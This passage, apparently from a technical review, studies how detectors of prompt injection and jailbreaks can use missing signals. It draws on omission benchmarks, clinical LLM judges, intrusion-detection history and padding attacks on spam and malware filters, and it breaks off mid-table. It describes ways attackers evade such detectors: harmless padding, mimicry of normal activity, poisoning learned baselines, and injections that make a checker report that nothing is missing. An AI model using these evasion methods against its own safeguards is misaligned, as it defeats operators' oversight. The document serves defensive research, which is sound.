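The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on pull requests. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models they retested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on pull requests. The same models did 56.9% worse on average at finding deletions. The choice of insertions may explain part of that gap, since a line about Harry Potter stands out in a code change.

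Fu and colleagues suggest that models have trouble detecting a deleted line because, unlike an inserted line, it leaves no tokens to attend to. To test this, they put a visible "missing line" marker at each gap, which raised scores by 41.9% on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%.

The gain from the markers fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also tell the model how many lines are missing and where, which would help any reader. Even with them, Claude scored only 64.9% on pull requests, so invisible gaps can't be the whole problem. A detector can't use this remedy, because placing the markers requires already knowing where the omissions are.

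### Results from 2026

Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026), in *Croissant Tasks*, reran the benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4. It scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers, compared with 72.7% and 96.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning in 2025. On pull requests, it scored 44.7% with the original prompt and 23.4% with a more general one, compared with 40.0% for the older model.

These figures are hard to compare with those from 2025 because coding agents ran the tests in batches and repeated the batches that failed checks. Before the researchers introduced this procedure, overall F1 with the two prompts was 71% and 59%, compared with 96% and 92% afterwards.

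On pull requests, the model's main error was listing too many lines as missing. With the original prompt, it found nearly all the deleted lines but listed an average of 13 per document, when only about four were missing. With the general prompt, it found 93% of them and listed an average of 26. A detector that made the same error would catch most omissions but raise many false alarms.

Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Uncanny Valley*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on contracts, pull requests and collections of maths problems. They inserted lines that suited each type of document and so stood out less than lines from Harry Potter. All three models still found nearly all the insertions in pull requests, but the researchers describe omission detection as "far from ceiling". Extended reasoning, which they tried only on contracts, consistently helped GPT-5.2 but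 mostly didn't help Gemini. Stray spaces inside words, a common result of scanning a document, made omissions in contracts harder to find.

Neither study included the strongest models available at the end of 2026. The results suggest that finding deleted lines is close to solved for simple texts, at least with repeated checks, but not for code. In both studies, the model also had the complete original to compare against. A detector rarely has the original, so it must first infer what the input should contain.

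### Clinical notes with a known omission

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to this one. Some doctors use AI systems that turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note, and a second model, the judge, often checks the note against the transcript. The researchers measured whether judges notice when the note leaves out something from the consultation.

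The researchers first needed notes with a known omission. Public collections include notes written by clinicians, but all 98 they checked differed from the corresponding transcripts in some important way. They therefore extracted a list of facts from each transcript, had three models audit the list, and repaired the note to match it. They then removed one fact from each repaired note.

Removing a fact completely was difficult because 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. Models from a different family checked the edits and accepted only 71 of 126 attempts at complete removal. The final evaluation used 293 notes with an omission, 202 with added or altered content, and 112 clean notes. In 143 of the notes with an omission, a fragment or restatement of the fact remained elsewhere.

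Fox and colleagues built eight judges from three choices: whether to check only that the note was faithful to the transcript or also that it was complete, whether to answer yes or no or give a score out of ten, and whether to ask once or combine eight answers. They compared each flawed note with its clean version and calculated

paired discrimination = (pairs where the flawed note scores lower + half of the ties) / all pairs

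As with AUROC, a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The last two columns of the table show how often each judge flagged a note shown without a clean version for comparison.

| Checks for | Answer | Times asked | Paired, added or altered content | Paired, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
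| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
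| Faithfulness and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every judge recognised added or altered content well (0.79 to 0.94) but omissions poorly (0.50 to 0.63). On single notes, an alarm from even the last judge in the table multiplies the odds of an omission by only about 1.3.

*IatroBench* (2026) found a similar weakness in judges of medical advice. The main model judge gave the lowest possible score for harm by omission to 477 of the 551 responses that a structured evaluation had marked as harmful for that reason.

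### Why rewording and voting did not help

When Fox and colleagues told the yes/no judge to also check for completeness, it flagged about four times as many notes with omissions, but also over three times as many clean ones. The instruction made the judge more likely to flag any note without giving it a way to tell which notes lacked something. A judge can check whether a symptom in the note was invented by looking for it in the transcript, but the question "is anything missing?" doesn't give it a particular fact to look for.

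Voting can average out random errors, but it can't add information that the individual answers lack. With one answer, the judge that scored completeness gave the flawed note a lower score in 27% of pairs and tied in 63%, for a paired discrimination of 0.585. With eight answers, it scored the flawed note lower in 43% and tied in 41%, for 0.634. Most of the apparent improvement came from breaking ties, some of which were broken in favor of the flawed note.

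In another experiment, an optimiser rewrote a prompt by trial and error. One rewritten prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original in paired discrimination on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones.

But the eight judges had to answer without reasoning first. On a subset of 151 pairs, extended reasoning raised one judge's score on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670. A Gemini judge also did better on single notes, catching about 20% of omissions at false-positive rates of 1% to 4%. Omissions remained much harder to catch than additions in both cases, but the worst results in the table are partly due to the model and its settings.

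### List the facts, then check each one

Replacing the open question with a series of specific ones was the most effective change. In one version, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes doubtful facts and grades the rest by importance. A model then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing. This version caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean ones.

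The other version uses a single prompt that the optimiser wrote. The prompt instructs the model to list the facts, check each one and score the note, and lets it reason as it does so. The system runs the prompt three times and flags the note if at least two scores are below ten. It caught 36.9% of notes with omissions at a false-positive rate of 6.2%, for about a tenth of the cost.

An alarm multiplies the odds that a note has an omission by about 9 in the first version and 6 in the second. If one note in five had an omission, about 70% of the first version's alarms would be correct.

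The list alone gave only part of the improvement. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. Asking for a separate answer on each fact raised it to 0.786. Averaging those answers would lose much of the benefit, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. On the same notes and at the same false-positive rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

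The advantage was smaller with the Gemini judge, where the rule caught 22.1% of omissions and a single open question caught 16.5%, both at 2.1% false positives. Neither version reliably detected an omission when the note restated the fact elsewhere. The first caught none of 57 such cases and the second caught four.

Both versions also flagged many more real notes from commercial products. The first flagged 51.7% of notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those that reviewers had cleared, and the second flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. The ratio between the two rates falls to about 2 for both versions, although some of the cleared notes probably lacked something. As with MTK, a threshold set on tidy examples didn't carry over to real ones.

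### A checklist for untrusted documents

Fox and colleagues studied accidental omissions, so their results don't show whether their method would detect attacks. Suppose a company's AI assistant pays invoices that arrive by email. The company's records show that a genuine invoice should contain an open order number, the supplier's usual bank account and the agreed price. An ordinary program could check for all three and hold the invoice if any is missing. A language model could check for items that people word in many ways, such as an explanation of how to cancel a contract.

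A short list is safer than a long one. If each item appears in 99% of genuine invoices, independently of the others, the share of genuine invoices that contain all m items is

b = 0.99^m

With three items, about 3% of genuine invoices lack at least one, and with ten items, nearly 10% do. Fox and colleagues had the same problem when they widened their rule to include less important facts as well as critical ones. The wider rule caught 59.0% of omissions but also flagged 35.7% of clean notes.

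Such a checklist may catch a forged invoice, but it would miss an injection added to a genuine one, because all the expected items would still be there. The clinical results support this concern, since the fact-checking system's average score separated notes with added or altered content from clean ones at only 0.661, compared with 0.939 for the best ordinary judge. A company would still need another detector for added instructions.

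For requests, the list could come from a written policy. An IT help desk might require an employee number and a manager's approval before it resets a password. If either is missing, the assistant can ask for it and wait. It doesn't have to decide whether the user is an attacker, so a false alarm delays an honest user only briefly.

The system should make the list of expected items before it reads the untrusted text, using a source the sender can't change. Otherwise, the sender could influence what counts as complete. A language model that checks the items still has to read that text, so an injection might cause it to report that everything is present. Known-answer detection has the same weakness.

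Having a model write the list from its general knowledge is riskier than using records or a policy. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models are much better at judging whether an item belongs in a set than at listing the whole set. In one test with complete answer keys, the largest model had an F1 of 0.77 for judging items and 0.48 for listing them. Asking a model to review the list may not fix this. Model reviewers noticed wrongly included items 30 percentage points more often than they raised false alarms on correct lists, but the margin for missing items was only 9 points, which could be chance.

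Models can also add requirements nobody asked for. When Chen and colleagues had models write tests for computer programs, the tests accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. A checklist with the same fault would flag harmless documents for lacking something they don't need. The models did far better, with an F1 of about 0.99, when the prompt stated an exact rule and they only had to turn it into code. A company with a clear policy could therefore have a model turn it into code and a person review the result.

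An open-ended chat usually has no record or policy for what a user's message should contain. A question about history or a request for a poem has no required parts, so a checker would have to invent them. But when a user asks the model to work with an outside document, a checker could list the requested items from the user's instruction alone and look for each one in the reply. This might reveal an injection that made the model abandon the task, but not one that made it finish the task and then do something else.

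## What intrusion detection learned from modelling normal behaviour

Without a list of what a harmless input should contain, a detector for missing signals has to learn what is normal from examples. Security engineers began using this approach in the 1980s with intrusion detection systems, which watch computers and networks for break-ins.

Dorothy Denning set out a general design in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). The system keeps a statistical profile of each user's behaviour, such as how many files they normally read in a day, and flags large departures from it. If a user averages 40 files a day with a standard deviation of 10, a system that allows four standard deviations would flag a day with more than 80. Nobody has to describe an attack in advance, but the system can raise false alarms because people's habits vary and can change suddenly when they start a new project.

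Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, modelled programs instead of people, choosing ones that run with full administrator rights, such as the mail program sendmail. These programs do a limited job in much the same way every day, and an attacker who takes one over may control the whole computer.

### A database of short sequences

A program opens files, sends data and starts other programs by making requests to the operating system, called system calls. Forrest and colleagues found that a program's complete list of calls differs from run to run, but the order of calls within short sequences is very consistent.

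*Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) describes a very simple detector that models normal behaviour. It slides a window along the system calls from normal runs and stores every sequence it finds. It then slides the same window along new runs and looks for sequences it has not stored.

Suppose the window covers three calls and a normal run is open, read, write, write, close. The database then holds "open, read, write", "read, write, write" and "write, write, close". In a new run, the fourth call is open instead of write.

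| Sequence in the new run | In the database? | Differences from the closest stored sequence |
|---|---|---|
| open, read, write | Yes | 0 |
| read, write, open | No | 1 |
| write, open, close | No | 1 |

Two of the three sequences are new, so the detector raises an alarm. Every call in the new run also appears in the normal one and only the order is new, so a window of one call would not detect the change. Li and Das (2004), in *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors*, give the general rule that the window must be at least as long as the shortest sequence in the attack that never occurred in the normal data. Here that sequence is "write, open", so a window of two would be enough.

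Hofmeyr and colleagues used a window of ten system calls. They sent 112 test messages through sendmail, which produced more than 1.5 million calls but only 1,318 different sequences, out of about 10¹⁷ that sendmail's 53 kinds of call could in principle form. With so little variety in normal use, the detector caught every attack they tried on three programs, including failed attempts. It also flagged harmless faults, such as two mailboxes forwarding messages to each other forever.

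The researchers had built the sendmail database to cover all normal use, so this test could not measure false alarms. To measure those, they recorded 2,766 real print jobs on 77 machines at MIT. They built a database from 700 of them and set the threshold so the detector would just catch the one printing attack they had. About one harmless job in 100 then caused a false alarm, or two a day. Doubling the number of training jobs halved the rate.

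Normal use also differed surprisingly widely between sites. A second database, from the University of New Mexico, covered the same printing program on the same operating system but shared only 141 sequences with MIT's, or 29% of the MIT total. Both databases detected the attack, but either would probably have raised many false alarms at the other site.

### How rare a false alarm has to be

Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms limit intrusion detectors more than missed attacks do, because attacks are rare, as in the calculations in the first section. Axelsson's example is a small office that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from attacks. If a detector flags 70% of the attack records and one in 100,000 of the others, 58% of its alarms are real. Flagging every attack record would raise that to only about two thirds.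 But if the detector flags one in 1,000 harmless records, only 2% of its alarms are real, even if it flags every attack record.

The target of one in 100,000 depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate. Nobody had studied this for intrusion alarms, so Axelsson relied on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. That research suggested that most people stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false.

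Axelsson then compared the target with published test results. Two anomaly detectors that used statistics of past behaviour had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Two detectors that analysed system-call sequences came close to the target, which supports the decision to model programs.

Whether a false alarm rate is manageable depends on the number of events. One false alarm per 100 print jobs looks very high by this standard, but MIT's machines printed only about 200 jobs a day, so an administrator could investigate the two resulting alarms. At the same rate, a chatbot that receives a million prompts a day would produce 10,000 false alarms daily.

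### Why learned detectors struggled in operation

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few real networks used learned anomaly detectors despite years of research. Part of their answer was that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has already seen than at spotting something new. They also argued that errors do more harm in intrusion detection than in a task like recommending books, because every false alarm takes up an analyst's time. They pointed as well to the lack of good training data, the difficulty of testing detectors soundly, and the enormous variety of ordinary network traffic.

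Their remaining objection is that an anomaly detector flags unusual events, and the operator has to find out whether they are dangerous. For example, when Hofmeyr and colleagues built the database from the first 700 MIT print jobs in order, the later jobs caused six false alarms. Three came from a machine that was missing a file needed for printing, and three from users printing through a link to another file. An administrator would want to know about the missing file, but only an investigation could distinguish the two cases.

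Recent results suggest that variety is still a serious problem. In *IDSMorph*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained earlier network detectors on one collection of traffic and tested them on others. F1 scores fell by an average of 55 points out of 100. When the detectors had labels for 5% of the new traffic, the drop was still more than 34 points. Fu and colleagues were promoting a rival system, so they had no incentive to make the older ones perform well, but the drops are very large.

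Their system, also called IDSMorph, narrows what counts as normal, much as Forrest and colleagues did. It builds a separate model for each online service, because people who use the same service produce similar traffic. In ten Google searches, for example, packet contents had a correlation of only about 0.6, while packet sizes had a correlation of about 0.99. IDSMorph groups each service's recent connections by similarity, takes the centre of the largest group as normal, and flags connections too far from it. It makes similar comparisons across related services and across the behaviour of whole clients. When Fu and colleagues moved it to a new network, its F1 fell by at most one point.

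### Attacks that resemble normal activity

Forrest and colleagues expected from the start to miss some attacks. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password, for instance, may cause no unusual system calls. In 2002, David Wagner and Paolo Soto showed that an attacker who knows what a system-call detector treats as normal can sometimes rearrange an attack so that every short sequence of calls in it looks normal. This is called a mimicry attack, and it is possible partly because the detector ignores most of what a program does, including which file it opens.

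The choice of score also matters. The 1996 version of the method measured the share of comparisons that failed, so a long stretch of normal activity could hide a short attack. In the five-call example, two of three sequences are unfamiliar, or 67%. If the program then produces 97 familiar sequences, the share falls to 2%. The 1998 version instead used the largest difference between any one sequence and the database. Normal activity after the attack can't lower that score, although rearranging the attack still can.

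Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2014), in *Unsupervised Anomaly-based Malware Detection using Hardware Features*, tested how well malware can imitate normal behaviour when the detector measures physical side effects. A processor can count events such as memory writes and wrongly predicted jumps. Their detector read four such counts every 512,000 instructions and learned the normal pattern from clean runs of a program. It achieved an AUROC of 0.995 in separating normal Internet Explorer activity from the small piece of attack code that downloads the rest of the malware.

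The attack code stood out because all four counts were unusually low, so the detector was detecting missing activity. Tang and colleagues tried to supply that activity by adding idle instructions, which change the counts without changing what the code does. The anomaly score fell at first, but rose again when they added too many. In the worst case, detection performance dropped by 6.5%.

The score rose again because normal activity has an upper limit as well as a lower one. Suppose a count is normally between 40 and 60, the attack produces 10, and each added block of instructions contributes 5. Six to ten blocks make the count look normal, and an eleventh pushes it too high. If each block also adds 15 to a second count with the same normal range and starting point, only two or three blocks bring that count into range, so no number of blocks makes both look normal. Tang and colleagues had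 this difficulty because most of their added instructions changed several counts at once.

A system-call database has no such upper limit, so a program can repeat a familiar sequence any number of times without looking strange. Imitation is therefore harder when a detector checks amounts, and harder still when it checks several that the attacker can't adjust separately. This may be why attackers had difficulty evading RTV, the jailbreak detector that checks 15 related numbers.

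But a determined attacker might do more damage than that 6.5%. Tang and colleagues added only one kind of idle instruction at a time, and they expected combinations to work better. They also did not build the imitation they considered most powerful, in which the attack borrows normal activity from the program itself. They thought it would be very hard because this kind of attack code usually has to fit into a few hundred bytes, a much tighter limit than someone writing a prompt faces.

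Network detectors have done much worse than this against imitation. Fu and colleagues tested disguises that encrypted malicious traffic, varied its size and timing, or copied the statistics of normal traffic. Earlier detectors' F1 scores fell by more than 66 points, while IDSMorph's fell by less than 2. They attribute IDSMorph's smaller drop partly to the relationships between clients and services, which an attacker doesn't reproduce by making a single connection look ordinary.

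IDSMorph also ran for a month on a research organisation's network while hired attackers chose their own methods and timing. It caught every recorded attack, and 99.99% of its alarms were real. Recorded attacks made up less than 0.0005% of the 2.27 billion traffic records, so these figures imply roughly one false alarm in the month. That is about 20,000 times better than Axelsson's target, which is a little hard to believe for a detector of unusual behaviour. The attacks may have been easier to distinguish because they were aimed at test machines in a separate part of the network.

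The design also has a weakness that Fu and colleagues acknowledge. It treats the largest group of similar connections as normal, so harmless traffic has to outnumber malicious traffic in each group. An attacker who floods a little-used service, or imitates normal use across many services at once, could change what the system accepts.

### Signals that the defender controls

Some of the most dependable alarms in computing also respond to something missing, but the defender decides in advance what signal should appear and has a program produce it, so no one has to learn what is normal.

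A heartbeat is a short message that a machine sends at fixed intervals to show that it is still running. Suppose a server sends one every minute, the network loses 1% of them at random, and the monitoring system raises an alarm after three misses in a row. The chance of losing any given three messages in a row is one in a million, so a healthy server would cause a false alarm roughly every two years. Real networks lose messages in bursts, which makes false alarms more common, but the defender can measure the bursts and wait for more misses before raising an alarm.

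If entry 1,044 follows entry 1,042 in a numbered log, someone or something has removed entry 1,043. An intruder could renumber the remaining entries to hide the gap, so careful operators copy each entry to another machine as soon as the program writes it. Numbering doesn't reveal events that the program never recorded. It also doesn't reveal the removal of the last few entries, but a separate heartbeat that reports the latest number can.

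The significance of a missing email signature depends on the sender's policy. A company can sign its outgoing mail with a secret key, and receivers can check the signature with a matching public key. Plenty of legitimate mail is unsigned, so a missing signature usually means little, but it means much more if the company has published a policy asking receivers to reject mail that fails authentication. Under DMARC, the usual standard for such policies, a message can also pass based on a check of the sending server, so receivers should reject it only if both checks fail. Mailing lists that alter messages can still break genuine signatures.

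In the first section's terms, b is close to 1 for these signals because a program produces them by rule. For numbered logs and signed mail, a is low only while the attacker lacks access to the copy or the key. An intruder who controls a server can keep its heartbeat going, and a fraudster who takes over an employee's account can send properly signed mail. A valid signature shows only where a message came from, so the message may still be malicious.

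### How language models compare

Normal use of a general chatbot varies much more than normal use of a mail program. Sendmail produced almost no new patterns after its first 3,000 calls, whereas people keep asking chatbots about new things in new ways. Forrest and colleagues noted that if every possible sequence occurred in normal use, their method could detect nothing. Even a smaller difference in variety seemed to affect the hardware detector. When Tang and colleagues moved it from a web browser to a PDF reader, which handles a narrower range of inputs, its AUROC for the attack's brief opening step rose from 0.68 to 0.86. An assistant that only books clinic appointments also handles a narrow range of inputs, so a model of its normal use is more likely to work.

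False alarms can be less of a problem for a chatbot than for a security team. Hofmeyr and colleagues preferred missed attacks to false alarms because extra layers of defence reduce missed attacks but add false alarms. Suppose two independent detectors each miss 30% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of harmless inputs. If an alarm from either one goes to a person, together they miss 9% of attacks but wrongly flag about 2% of harmless inputs. In Anthropic's classifiers, described in the first section, an alarm from the first layer only triggers a second check. An anomaly detector with far too many false alarms for an analyst could still be useful as the first stage of such a system.

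For this kind of detection, the biggest disadvantage of language models is that the attacker's text helps produce most of the expected signals. An operating system records system calls from outside the program, and a processor counts events without relying on the running code to report them. For a chatbot, the signal is usually the text, the activations it causes or a reply the model writes after reading it. Even in known-answer detection, the model that repeats the key also reads the attack. A program outside the model could number an agent's actions or check a signature on the user's instruction without reading any untrusted text. Like the signature on an email, the signature on an instruction would prove where it came from but not that the resulting action was safe.

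Normal use can also change faster for a chatbot than for a mail program. A mail program behaves differently after an update or a change of settings, and an administrator can plan to rebuild the database then. A chatbot's users may take up a new subject within hours of a news event. A new version of the model changes the activations for every prompt, so a detector that uses them needs new reference data before the new version is deployed. For agents, even smaller changes can matter. Unfamiliar tool names caused errors in the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested.

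Learning continuously from live traffic, as IDSMorph does, would help a chatbot's detector keep up. It would also let attackers influence what counts as normal, a risk Axelsson had already described for intrusion detectors. IDSMorph is protected because harmless connections usually outnumber malicious ones within each service. A chatbot's prompts don't divide as neatly into groups, and one persistent attacker could easily write most of the prompts in a small group on an unusual subject.

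## Padding with harmless content in spam, malware and prompts

Spammers used harmless content to evade detection long before jailbreaks existed. Email filters in the early 2000s scored messages by their words, so spammers added ordinary words to get past them. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how well this worked on two common types of filter, which they trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate.

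### How ordinary words cancel suspicious ones

Both filters give each word a weight and add up the weights of the words in a message. One of them, naive Bayes, uses

weight of a word = log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

A word that appears in 8% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail has a weight of log 8, or about 2.1. A word with the opposite pattern has a weight of −2.1, so the two cancel out. Suppose a message scores 6 and the filter blocks anything above 2. Adding two words with weights of −2.1 lowers the score to 1.8, and the message gets through with all its suspicious words still in it.

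The negative weights make such a filter partly absence-based, since a message without ordinary words scores higher than the same message with them.

Lowd and Meek set the filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, partly because users had mislabelled some messages. They estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. An attacker who could only guess at good words from public text needed at least 112 words for the naive Bayes filter and 149 for the maximum entropy filter. An attacker who could send test messages needed only 29 for naive Bayes and 9 for maximum entropy. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam in normal use, but it gave some words very large negative weights. Its strongest word supplied 63% of what a typical blocked message needed to get through.

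Random dictionary words backfired because spammers already used them so often that the filters had learned to treat them as signs of spam. Retraining can turn any word that spammers overuse into a sign of spam. Before retraining, the attacks based on test messages cut the amount of blocked spam by 63% to almost 100%. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on attacked messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attacks. This defense works only while the operator can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

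Later text classifiers had the same weakness. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) found in *All You Need is "Love"* that all seven hate-speech detectors they tested were vulnerable to simple changes, such as adding unrelated harmless words, and that training on altered examples didn't fully fix this. Language models used as topic filters failed similarly when Lei and colleagues disguised off-topic questions as requests the assistant would normally handle.

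### Why a monotone detector can't count absences

A monotone detector would stop this kind of attack, because adding content can never lower its alarm. Write s(x) for the alarm score of an input x, and x + c for the same input with content c added. A detector is monotone if

s(x + c) ≥ s(x) for every input x and every addition c

A detector that treats the absence of a feature f as evidence of attack has to lower its alarm when f appears, at least for some inputs:

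s(x + f) < s(x)

If an attacker can add f, then f is one of the possible additions c, and the two conditions contradict each other. So no monotone detector can count the absence of a feature as evidence of an attack if an attacker can add that feature. More training data or a larger model can't change this, because it follows from the definitions.

Suppose a detector scores an input by counting how many of ten expected features are missing, and flags any score of 5 or more. An attack with two of the features scores 8 and is flagged. If the attacker adds harmless content that supplies six more, the score falls to 2 and the input passes, although its malicious part hasn't changed. A monotone detector that gave the original attack a score of 8 would have to give the padded version at least 8. Such a detector can't treat the presence of the ten features as evidence that an input is harmless,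 so it has to rely on other evidence.

The conflict disappears when the attacker can't add the feature. A stranger can add polite phrases or a paragraph about banking to a message but not a valid signature from the bank, so a detector can safely treat a missing signature as suspicious.

Padding can also make an absence-based detector more likely to raise an alarm. With Attention Tracker, for example, more outside text tends to leave less attention for the user's instruction, which triggers the alarm. This may make padding less useful for evasion, but it also helps explain the detector's false alarms on long documents.

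### Detectors that ignore harmless evidence

The simplest way to build a monotone detector is to forbid negative weights. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, tried this on malware and spam. In its basic form, the detector flags an input if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n ≥ t, with every w_i ≥ 0

Here x_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it isn't, and t is the threshold. Harmless examples still help set the threshold during training, but features typical of them get zero weight. The researchers tested attackers who knew everything about the models but could only add content.

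| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, non-negative | Attacks that evaded it, ordinary | Attacks that evaded it, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, a neural network that reads program files | 94.1% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| Short byte sequences in program files | 95.5% | 91.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2006 data | 96.5% | 82.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2007 data | 99.7% | 93.6% | 100% | 0% |

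The accuracy figures are for unpadded inputs. On the malware tests, most of the drop in accuracy came from missed malware. The non-negative version of MalConv caught 88.8% of malware, compared with 97.2% for the standard version, while the share of its alarms that were correct barely changed.

The 0.6% is surprising, since a monotone detector should never miss an attack because of added content. Fleshman and colleagues traced it to how MalConv pads short files to a fixed length with an "end of file" marker. Malware in the training data tended to be smaller than harmless software, so the network learned to treat the marker as a slight sign of malware. Adding content to a file replaced some of the markers, which removed evidence. A prompt detector that cuts its input to a fixed length could have a similar fault, because text added at the start can push other text past the cutoff.

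Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) argue in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that every robust detector can be expressed as a monotone detector. They call a detector robust if none of the changes available to an attacker can turn a "malicious" decision into a "harmless" one. Suppose the decision is itself a feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless. The attacker's changes can never lower it from 1 to 0, so a detector that reports this feature is monotone. The published proof uses scores and assumes that the attacker's changes never lower them, which is slightly more than the definition guarantees, but the argument is sound for decisions.

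The result nearly restates the definition of robustness, and it doesn't show how to find good features. But it does show that no detector can rely on ordinary harmless content and still resist padding.

It also shows that the designer has to look for features that attackers can't lower. Suppose malware can replace one command with another that does the same job. The replacement lowers the count of the first command and raises the count of the second, so a detector shouldn't rely on the first count alone. The sum of the two counts is a safer feature because it stays the same.

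Gimenez and colleagues compared monotone and ordinary models on several sets of features. The last column of the table shows how many of 200 malware samples withstood all eight automated attacks.

| Features | Model | AUROC | Samples that no attack got past the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chosen by hand as hard to change | Monotone trees | 0.762 | 100% |
| 40 chosen by hand as hard to change | Ordinary trees | 0.923 | 99.0% |
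| A standard set of several thousand | Monotone trees | 0.927 | 73.5% |
| A standard set of several thousand | Ordinary trees | 0.975 | 75.0% |
| Standard features that no example attack lowered | Monotone trees | 0.867 | 100% |
| Standard features that no example attack lowered | Ordinary trees | 0.938 | 100% |

On the full standard feature set, the monotone model was no more robust than the ordinary one, because attackers could lower the values of some features. On the safer features, ordinary trees resisted nearly every attack and ranked files much better. Choosing the right features seems to have mattered more than monotonicity. However, each attack was limited to 60 seconds, and the ordinary trees offer no guarantee against stronger attacks.

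### MalSets and the price of monotonicity

By late 2026, this approach had led to MalSets, an Android malware detector described in *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026). MalSets treats an app as a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. A text encoder and a small network turn each string into 200 numbers. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps only the largest value from any string, then adds up the 200 results using non-negative weights.

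With two numbers instead of 200, an app with strings at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4) becomes (0.9, 0.4). Adding a string at (0.3, 0.8) changes this to (0.9, 0.8). Adding strings can't lower either number, so it can't lower the final score.

Taking the maximum isn't enough to prevent evasion. In a version with unrestricted weights, some of the 200 numbers counted as signs of a harmless app, and attackers could raise those. Averaged over the test period, the best-informed attacker evaded detection with 96.5% of the malware this version had originally detected. None of the five attackers ever evaded MalSets.

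This protection made MalSets worse at detecting malware among unmodified apps. On apps from July 2022 to December 2024, it had an F1 score of 38.4, compared with 48.1 for the unrestricted version. Both scores are low partly because the apps changed over time and only about a tenth were malware. MalSets still did better than an older type of monotone detector built on decision trees, which scored 23.9.

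Herzog and colleagues attribute this drawback to the detector's inability to use absence as evidence. If a malicious app differs from a harmless one only by lacking some harmless features, a monotone detector can't flag the malicious app without also flagging the harmless one. Their figures suggest that this was true of 32% of the malware when detectors used a fixed list of 10,000 features, since for each of these malicious apps, some harmless app had all the same listed features. When the detector could read every string, the share fell to 3%, so more detailed evidence of harm reduced the need for evidence from absence.

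Whether MalSets is better than the unrestricted version depends on how many attackers use padding. When no malware was padded, MalSets's F1 was about 10 points lower. In another test, attackers modified every malicious app, and the detectors learned from some of the modified apps each month. MalSets then had an F1 of 38.4, while the unrestricted version had 36.7 or 30.3, depending on how extensively the attackers modified the apps. An operator who expects little padding might do better with the unrestricted version and frequent retraining.

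Strict monotonicity probably causes more false alarms for prompts than for spam or malware, because harmless words can change the meaning of the words around them. "How do I kill" sounds alarming until the sentence continues with "a frozen computer process". A strictly monotone detector that flags the opening words would have to flag the whole question too.

### Averages and maximums over segments

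A compromise is to split a prompt into segments, score each one with an ordinary detector, and use the highest score. If one segment scores 0.9 and nine harmless ones score 0.05, the average is (0.9 + 9 × 0.05) / 10 = 0.135, while the maximum is 0.9. With 99 harmless segments, the average falls to about 0.06, and the maximum is still 0.9.

A detector that scores each segment separately and keeps the highest score can make limited use of absence. It can raise a segment's score because the segment lacks a particular signal, and harmless segments elsewhere can't lower the maximum. However, harmless content mixed into the malicious segment can still lower that segment's score. Added text can also shift the segment boundaries and split a malicious sentence in two, which is a reason to let segments overlap.

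Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, tested this idea on spam. Their filter estimates the probability p_j that each part of a message is spam and combines the estimates as

P(message is spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_m)

One strongly suspicious part is enough to give a high result. The researchers added 500 harmless words to half of the spam and set each filter so that 90% of the messages it blocked were spam.

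| How the filter reads a message | Spam caught before padding | Spam caught after padding |
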